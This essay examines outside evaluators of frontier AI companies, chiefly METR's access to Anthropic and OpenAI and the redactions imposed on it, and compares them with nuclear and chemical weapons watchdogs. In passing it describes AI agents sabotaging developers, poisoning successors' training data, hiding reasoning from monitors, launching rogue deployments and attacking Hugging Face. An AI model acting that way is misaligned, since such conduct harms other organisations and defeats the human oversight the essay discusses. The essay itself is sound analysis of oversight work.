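In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools. METR had spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, mostly from documents and interviews. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee, can see records that customers can't, but the company can still limit what evidence they publish. When METR reported in November on how much Anthropic's research had sped up, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

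### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acts on its own against its developers' intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. The report listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low because it thought Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

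METR reviewed this argument that October. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared, including the uncut report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from its tests and interviews with key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, though it had to take many of the answers on trust.

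METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch, though METR considered this unlikely. A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. These corrections improved the report, but the public could not see most of them.

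Anthropic also asked METR to comment on what it had cut from the public version. METR compared the two versions and judged the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. The cuts covered details that competitors could use, such as how Anthropic filters its training data.

The next reviews led to more revision. In March 2026 METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. In May METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

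Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people are poor at estimating what it asked about. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

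METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic revised the report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected in the public version. METR published both reviews and recommended the original one, so there is still a public record of what was wrong before the revision. In the updated review, METR added that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

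### Four companies in one report

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR judged arguments the company had written. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR itself chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's written reasoning. Each also explained how its staff used and monitored AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

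METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means for one that would hold up well against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

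The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing details mattered a lot to its conclusions.

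METR was unusually frank about how needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It said it had been slow to object to redactions, had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The Future of Life Institute, which needs much less from the companies, ranks them openly. One reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for a voluntary scheme, though readers can at least tell from METR's admissions which way its report is likely to be biased.

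### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's next major investigation covered an attack that OpenAI's agents had already made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August 2026 METR published what it calls a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Unlike a risk forecast, an investigation like this can draw on records of what the agents did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that METR tried to publish as much of its evidence as it could. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its code or the instructions it gave AI models during the analysis. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. This is partly a judgement on her own employer, but readers can test it by reading the report, which they could not do if METR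 had published only a verdict that OpenAI's agents were safe or unsafe.

### The September pledges and the terms of access

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged to go further. By then, models had misbehaved in several incidents, and both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

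Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company would therefore show the material to outsiders, who would publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

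Six METR employees received the equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

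Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic wrote these criteria and chose the evaluators. OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November.

METR's terms with the companies varied widely within a few months. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the September summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed even stricter terms, which predated the new arrangement.

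| METR publication, 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, their written reasoning and private information about their use | Leave without notice; remove non-public information |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | The model for 10 working days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the text |
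| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Block publication; remove any part |
| Research acceleration report, November | Internal research data and about 15 interviews | Decline requests; remove non-public information |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked the whole text. In November it had less power over METR's conclusions but removed far more, probably because of what METR had seen. A short review of a written argument contains few trade secrets, whereas measurements of how quickly a company's research is advancing are valuable to its competitors. A redaction right, the contractual power to remove information before publication, therefore matters more when an evaluator has deeper access.

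### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR did most of the work for its November report before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.

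METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staff numbers. It got more access than it expected, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

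- In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range better reflects the overall uncertainty. News reports simplified the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than one about well-specified tasks.

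Access to unreleased models' scores made an important difference to judging the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks the single jump no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. METR could also date each of these models by when most Anthropic employees began using it, which an outsider watching product launches would not know.

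METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the wording made the speed-up sound further from two than the company's own figures did.

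The exact figure affected a safety commitment. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. METR could publish its finding even though it was unwelcome to Anthropic, its host.

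### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The material missing from the public text included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

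Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help competing developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress would be harmful if progress is already dangerously fast. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which ones were needed for safety. In 2025, METR said the redactions to Anthropic's report were justified. This time it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

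METR's right to disclose the redactions was therefore valuable, because it let readers know that important evidence existed and which conclusions depended on it. Epoch AI had lacked a comparable right to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. METR's readers still did not know whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence as METR did, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

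Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An AI company's claims about its priorities are hard to judge without such figures, but METR had no power to insist on them and could only report that the check had been dropped.

Outsiders have still found something to test in the public version. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's share is too high because a company whose researchers work faster will also want more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

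*L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

Here *L* is research labour by people or AI, and *C* is the computing available for research. If AI doubles the effective labour, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress becomes twice as fast, so AI's direct help accounts for slightly less than half of the gain.

Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share is likewise under 50 percent. It assumes that Anthropic increased its research computing in step with AI's help, because it had a strong incentive to. METR's staff had seen internal data that Tadepalli had not, but they called their 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. Readers without the redacted evidence have no good way to choose between the two figures, which matter for policy. Tadepalli notes that limits on computing for experiments would do more to slow AI research if that computing drives much of the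 acceleration.

### Is going inside worth it?

Apollo Research argues that embedding evaluators in AI companies is necessary. METR's experience gives that view considerable support, because nobody testing only released products could have seen the scores of unreleased models or the private version of Anthropic's August report. Continuous access could also help evaluators check repairs, if the company allowed it. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

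Cotra worries more about what evaluators publish than about how much access they get. She argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A trusted expert's verdict is therefore worth less than it would be in a mature field. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible so outside scientists can reach their own conclusions.

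She gives two further reasons for this. Competing companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one and present its approval as proof.

Under Anthropic's approach, the public has to take more on trust. Anthropic's best reply to Cotra is that requiring publication could reduce what evaluators see, because a company will not open its most sensitive records if everything in them may be published. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but METR's November report, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of her standard on the evidence that mattered most. Inside access improved METR's own knowledge much more than the public's ability to check it.

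SE Gyges is harsher in "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?", arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR plainly lacks authority, since Anthropic could refuse requests and drop a check. The criticism about staff is also strong, because two and a half people can examine one question carefully in eleven weeks but cannot watch a whole company.

The charge about independence is harder to settle. Frontier AI companies often want to hire the people who have the skills to evaluate them. One member of METR's November team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Staff at METR and Anthropic also know each other, and an Anthropic employee initiated an earlier exercise in which METR tested the company's defences from inside. Such ties can make criticism awkward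 even when no money is involved.

METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public several times. In May it rejected the company's supporting argument, and in November it questioned the company's wording, suggested that a warning threshold had been crossed and complained about the redactions. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This record suggests that METR does not simply approve what it sees, but it gives less assurance that METR did not soften some criticisms, as it admitted doing in some cases for the Frontier Risk Report.

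Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the November investigation and wished it had redacted less, but accepted the redactions if there would otherwise have been no report. He has been less satisfied with OpenAI because he thinks its terms for outside assessors fall short of its September pledge. Having four assessors does make OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, but it also lets the company give more work to the most agreeable. It also doesn't help if the terms prevent all four from seeing or publishing what matters.

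He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read METR's full report. If they kept it confidential, legislators, who do not need Anthropic's permission, could compare METR's conclusions with the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. This would not give outside scientists the evidence Cotra wants them to have.

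## Access, funding and credibility compared across the cases

METR had far more access to Anthropic in 2026 than any blogger had to Ghouta, but unlike the bloggers, it could not publish all of its evidence. The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the strongest effect supported by reasonable evidence, which is often smaller than what the group's supporters claim.

| Case | What outsiders saw | Who paid | Why people believed it | Strongest effect shown |
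|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test site, 1986 | Ground vibrations, at stations the host allowed | American foundations | The visitors used their own instruments | A House vote to limit tests, later dropped |
| Natanz, 2002 | Satellite pictures, after a tip | Foundations | Anyone could buy the pictures, and inspectors soon confirmed the finding | A corrected public account of the site |
| American stockpile, to 2010 | Budgets and official hints | Foundations and donors | The estimates had a long public record | A standard reference |
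| Chinese silos, 2021 | Satellite pictures | Foundations and donors | The analysts opposed an American build-up | Lawmakers cited the silos to argue for new weapons |
| Yellow rain, 1980s | Leaf samples and released files | Universities, a museum and government laboratories | Several laboratories got the same results | The charge lost its scientific basis |
| Birjinni, 1992 | Soil and bomb fragments | Private donors | A government laboratory tested samples with a custody record | Evidence at a genocide trial |
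| Ghouta, 2013 | Videos and satellite pictures | Private donors and amateurs' own time | Rivals could repeat the measurements | A corrected range for the rocket |
| Warhead exercises, 2008–10 | A mock inspection | Governments, including a host | The observer had no weapons secrets | A public description of a workable procedure |
| Landmine Monitor | Public records and governments' replies | Governments and private donors | A written treaty set the standard | A criminal investigation in Ukraine |
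| AI data centres | Satellite pictures and permits | Mostly one grant-maker | The method and corrections are public | A chief executive's claim refuted |
| AI company scorecards | Company documents and surveys | Donors and universities | The criteria are public | More disclosure, for a time |
| METR's outside tests | Models' work on set tasks | Donors, with free use of models | The method is public | A standard chart for forecasters |
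| METR inside AI companies | Internal records and unreleased models | Donors, with free use of models | METR had criticised its hosts before | Revised risk reports and repaired security flaws |

Companies and governments under scrutiny made changes most often in the AI cases, but those changes were small. A company can revise a report in a week, whereas a government that gives up a weapon loses something it spent years building.

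### Consent and adverse findings

Groups that needed nobody's consent produced most of the findings that embarrassed the governments or companies being watched. Iran, China and SpaceX could not stop outsiders from studying pictures of their sites. The scientists who disputed the yellow rain claims got samples from other governments and used a law that forced American agencies to release files. These groups also made most of the large public errors, partly because they had no host to tell them what they had misread. Examples include the estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads and the map that traced a short-range rocket to a distant base.

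When a host wanted to be believed, visitors mostly confirmed what it had told them. The Americans in Kazakhstan found no sign that the Soviets were breaking their moratorium, and visitors to France confirmed that the plants it said it had closed were shut. Governments with nothing to hide are the most likely to invite visitors, so these findings don't show that the visitors were gullible. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a partial exception, because visitors there found evidence of a treaty violation as well as evidence against the Pentagon's worst suspicion.

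Watchdogs sometimes reported unfavorable findings about hosts that could end their work. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's low estimate of one risk if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report. Its findings on the Hugging Face attack were more damaging to the host. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the attack had seemed to involve one or two agents, but METR found about 700.

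METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of that work. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, could remove any non-public information and gave feedback on the report's tone. Three researchers had planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps. The researchers got better evidence because OpenAI was willing to fill those gaps, whereas Syria had no interest in helping the people who studied Ghouta in this way. But METR also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls.

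METR used to work under much worse terms. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, so the public might not have heard about an alarming result. In 2026, companies could still leave METR's industry-wide assessment without anyone announcing it. The adverse findings on record therefore come from hosts that tolerated them, and there is no way to count those that went unpublished.

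### A small field that lost its largest donor

Private donors gave about $47 million a year for work on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Toma compares this with US government spending of $63.4 billion a year, well over a thousand times as much. Only part of the private money paid for watchdogs. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy*, an older review, estimated that the major American foundations gave about $30 million a year. It found that most of this money supported policy research and education, with some for advocacy and unofficial diplomacy.

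A few foundations dominate the funding. The first edition of the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* counted $283 million in the wider field of peace and security, 67 percent of it from 15 funders. In 2018 the three largest funders gave nearly 40 percent of about $240 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is one of the three. The median grant that year was $40,000, too little to pay an experienced analyst for long.

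The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about $15 million of the $47 million, told grantees in early 2021 that it was leaving the nuclear field. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the foundation's last nuclear programme gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations. Consultants had found no "clear line of sight" from the programme's strategy to its longer-term goals in the time allowed. The foundation's own *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* gives much the same reason and describes $30 million in closing grants.

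Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that it can be unrealistic to expect sweeping change within five to ten years. He has an interest in saying so, and his association called the withdrawal a blow in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. But the history supports him. NRDC's stations came ten years before the test-ban treaty, and the soil from Birjinni took 14 years to reach a court. A funder that wants visible results within a few years will tend to undervalue monitoring, especially monitoring that works by deterrence.

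Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", although a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million, which reduced the predicted gap to only about $5 million a year. The head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called MacArthur's exit disruptive, while the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable. The groups in most danger were probably those with few other large donors, and Toma's data showed that MacArthur supported a number of these.

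Other foundations have since filled some of the gap. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview and two partners started a joint fund with $10.2 million to give out over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year, and some of it came from foundations that already supported the field. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which shared $5.4 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising proposals asked for more than $68 million.

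Only two of the 12 projects were mainly about monitoring or verification. VERTIC got $473,500 to estimate China's nuclear programme from open sources, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify the treaty banning nuclear weapons in space. Most of the others dealt with deterrence, dialogue or crisis modelling. Private work on chemical weapons has had less funding, and the Harvard Sussex Program also depended mainly on MacArthur.

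### The donors behind AI evaluation

AI evaluators and trackers now have more money than most nuclear watchdogs ever did. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. That is about one and a half times what all private donors gave for nuclear work in a typical year before 2021, although METR may spend it over several years.

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave roughly 96 percent of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.7 million for the data centre tracker. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities as MacArthur did, Epoch would have to replace nearly all its large donations.

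METR's donors are more varied. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that also funded related work at the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. But two of its donors, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support Epoch and the research group FAR.AI, which announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). So several organisations that look independent of each other could lose funding at the same time.

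### Taking money from the watched party

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI made with OpenAI's money, is the best case for the common view that a watchdog must never take money from those it watches. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, but that the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that the work had a sponsor. Epoch could therefore have told them, and avoided part of the damage, without breaking its agreement.

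Other cases don't fit the rule well. Landmine Monitor took American money for its other chapters and still criticised the United States. Epoch lists xAI among the organisations it worked with in 2025, on model evaluations, but soon afterwards contradicted Elon Musk's claim about xAI's data centre. The xAI work was probably a small part of Epoch's income, so Epoch could afford to lose it.

Refusing money does not make a group independent either. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from some AI company employees if they made up less than half of its funding, but it now refuses all donations from employees of frontier companies. Even with these rules, METR still needs good relations with the companies.

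A group may also have a stake in the industry without taking a company's money. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it could gain from the growth it measures. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a company with outside investors. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. That director can raise objections, but the other two can outvote them. Apollo plans to add a second independent seat if the board grows to six.

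The cases suggest that money from the watched party does the most harm when the watchdog hides it, when it pays for a large share of the work, or when the payer can control what the watchdog publishes. FrontierMath had all of these problems to some degree, while Landmine Monitor names its funders, has many of them and keeps control of its text.

### What made outsiders credible

Evidence that an opponent could check was the most valuable. Higgins and Postol disagreed about who had fired the rockets at Ghouta but estimated similar ranges for them, as did an anonymous blogger with no reputation. Some evidence is harder for readers to check. Nobody could collect the same soil from Birjinni again, so the groups relied on a custody record and a laboratory that had no part in the accusation.

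A watchdog's good record on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. NRDC counted Soviet tests fairly well but badly overestimated their yield, and the Institute and Postol were each right about one case and wrong about another. A record is most useful for judging another claim of the same type, such as next year's estimate of the American stockpile.

Published corrections can show where a watchdog tends to make mistakes, which a record of successes cannot. Readers of Epoch's log, for example, can learn to trust its guesses about chips less than its counts of cooling fans.

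Findings that disappoint a group's own side are rarer and quite persuasive. The analysts who found China's silos wanted fewer American weapons, and Landmine Monitor reported that Ukraine had used mines when most of its government funders supported Ukraine against Russia. Neither group had an obvious motive to invent the result. Judging credibility this way favours surprising claims, though, and a group might publish one partly to look fair.

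Professional standing helped people get a hearing but did little to settle disputes. Clyde Snow could testify in Baghdad because he was a recognised forensic expert. In the yellow rain dispute, established scientists disagreed with each other, and their credentials were no help in explaining why other laboratories failed to find the toxins. Evidence that others could check mattered more in the end, although it persuaded scientists much more than it did the Reagan administration.

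### Research on experts and governments

Outsiders with good evidence also need the right political conditions. In his lecture slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) counts restraints on nuclear testing and the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of scientists and activists who worked across the Cold War divide. He lists several things that helped them: the two sides had roughly equal forces, the arms race was expensive, and many Americans were protesting against it. Soviet leaders also respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. Disputes over other matters, such as human rights or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, could get in the way.

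Velikhov's role in the seismic project fits this pattern well. Meselson's fits less well, because he had a friend close to Nixon and did not have to compete on equal terms. In both cases, the leader was already looking for options. Evangelista is cautious about applying the Soviet lessons to China. He asks whether scientists there have the same access to leaders, and points out that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are more common than Soviet-American contacts were, and so less special.

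Participants tend to claim more influence in their own accounts. Evangelista quotes a 1972 Soviet report on the Pugwash meetings, in which its author, Millionshchikov, credited Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Millionshchikov also made the more modest and more believable claim that the meetings let well-informed people advise their governments unofficially. A list of treaties that followed the meetings does not pass Betsill and Corell's test of influence, because it cannot show that the meetings changed what negotiators did.

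### Allies with power

Most of the stronger effects in the table depended on someone who could vote, inspect, prosecute or negotiate. The House of Representatives turned the argument about Soviet testing into a bill. The IAEA entered Natanz, and UN inspectors took samples at Ghouta, which videos could not replace. A court used the evidence from Birjinni. A government outside the dispute could also help, as Britain's did when its laboratory tested samples from Iraq and Southeast Asia. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, gives private groups much of the credit for ideas about cutting nuclear forces, but says Reagan needed Gorbachev to make the cuts.

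Without such allies, good evidence often achieved little. The scientists who disputed the yellow rain charge could not get the administration to withdraw it, and Myanmar's army has kept laying mines despite more than 25 years of reports. But allies have their own aims, and the lawmakers who cited China's silos wanted the opposite of what the analysts wanted.

Some of these allies are now short of money. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on American funding for two leading international nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that both directly serve American interests. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) argues for more support for the chemical weapons inspectorate. Private groups cannot replace the inspectorates, so if they shrink, a correct warning from outside will be less likely to lead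 to an inspection.

In AI, state prosecutors have started to use their powers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. It dates the subpoena to earlier in the week that METR published its investigation, so METR's report probably did not prompt it. The report could still help prosecutors decide which records to ask for.

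### The reports nobody remembers

All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because people write about successes and forget reports that nobody acted on. Suppose watchdogs publish 100 reports and 10 of them change something. If historians describe 8 of those 10 but only 6 of the other 90, a reader will find 14 cases and see success in 57 percent of them, when the true rate was 10 percent.

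The sources make this worse, because Paine, Cochran, von Hippel and Meselson all wrote about events they took part in, and organisations describe their own effects while looking for support. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* combines an account of the year's work with an appeal for $3 million. Apollo Research says its findings "shifted the field", and mentions press coverage and an entry in the US Congressional record. The coverage and the entry show that people noticed the work, which is among the weaker kinds of effect.

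The record includes watchdogs' dramatic errors as well as their successes, so it is not simply too favorable to them. Correct reports that were ignored are the most likely to disappear. Few people have heard of Human Rights Watch's account of the apparent nerve agent attack on Jrouh, for example, though it survives. Unfunded work leaves even less trace, and the nuclear consortium turned down more than 97 percent of its applicants.

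The missing reports also weaken conclusions about causes. Most successful watchdogs had powerful allies, but many forgotten ones may have had them too. The recorded failures, such as the long campaign against Myanmar's mines, suggest that allies matter, but there are too few to show how much. A better test would take every report that several groups published in a fixed period and trace what happened to each. Landmine Monitor and the Nuclear Notebook would be good places to start, because they come out on a schedule whether or not there is anything dramatic to report.

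## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that a watchdog should look for evidence that cannot be hidden, publish it, build a record, work from a written standard, find powerful allies and keep its income independent. Some of these lessons apply to frontier AI better than others. Data centres are as visible as enrichment plants, but a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and the organisation being watched is usually a company with trade secrets and lawyers. New laws may give outsiders a legal right to some access, although the first American law to require independent AI audits will not require them until 2028.

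### The comparison with nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have checked compliance with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did fail. IAEA inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and governments gave inspectors much stronger powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

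Nuclear inspectors also have an unusual advantage because the hardest step in making a bomb is getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium, which are rare and emit radiation. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, so Baker considers only rules on training models with thousands of such chips. He concludes that the main difficulties of verifying those rules could be reduced to ones that states have managed before. First, though, engineers would need affordable ways to check how chips have been used without exposing a company's data, and states would need to start a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

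Baker's conclusion is less encouraging for private watchdogs than for governments. His method relies on mechanisms built into the chips and on inspectors who visit data centres to check for tampering, and a private group can demand neither. Better algorithms also let a developer do the same work with less computing, so any limit based on computing would need regular revision.

Other writers reject the nuclear model altogether. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who call non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI, and Christopher Hobbs and Ian Stewart, who argue similarly. The paper summarises the usual objections as differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. These are good reasons not to copy the whole IAEA, since no treaty obliges anyone to admit AI inspectors and companies do most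 of the AI development.

Krawec's answer is to examine 24 of the IAEA's tools separately. She discusses three in detail:

- **An inventory of materials.** Nuclear plants must send the IAEA an itemised list of their nuclear material. A data centre could list its chips in the same way, but Krawec rates this as hard to achieve because no authority exists that could demand the list.
- **Voluntary reporting.** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. AI companies could likewise publish more about incidents and outside audits. She rates this in the middle, since it depends on their willingness.
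- **A database of open sources.** IAEA software collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec thinks an AI version is the most practical of the three, because a private group could build it without anyone's consent.

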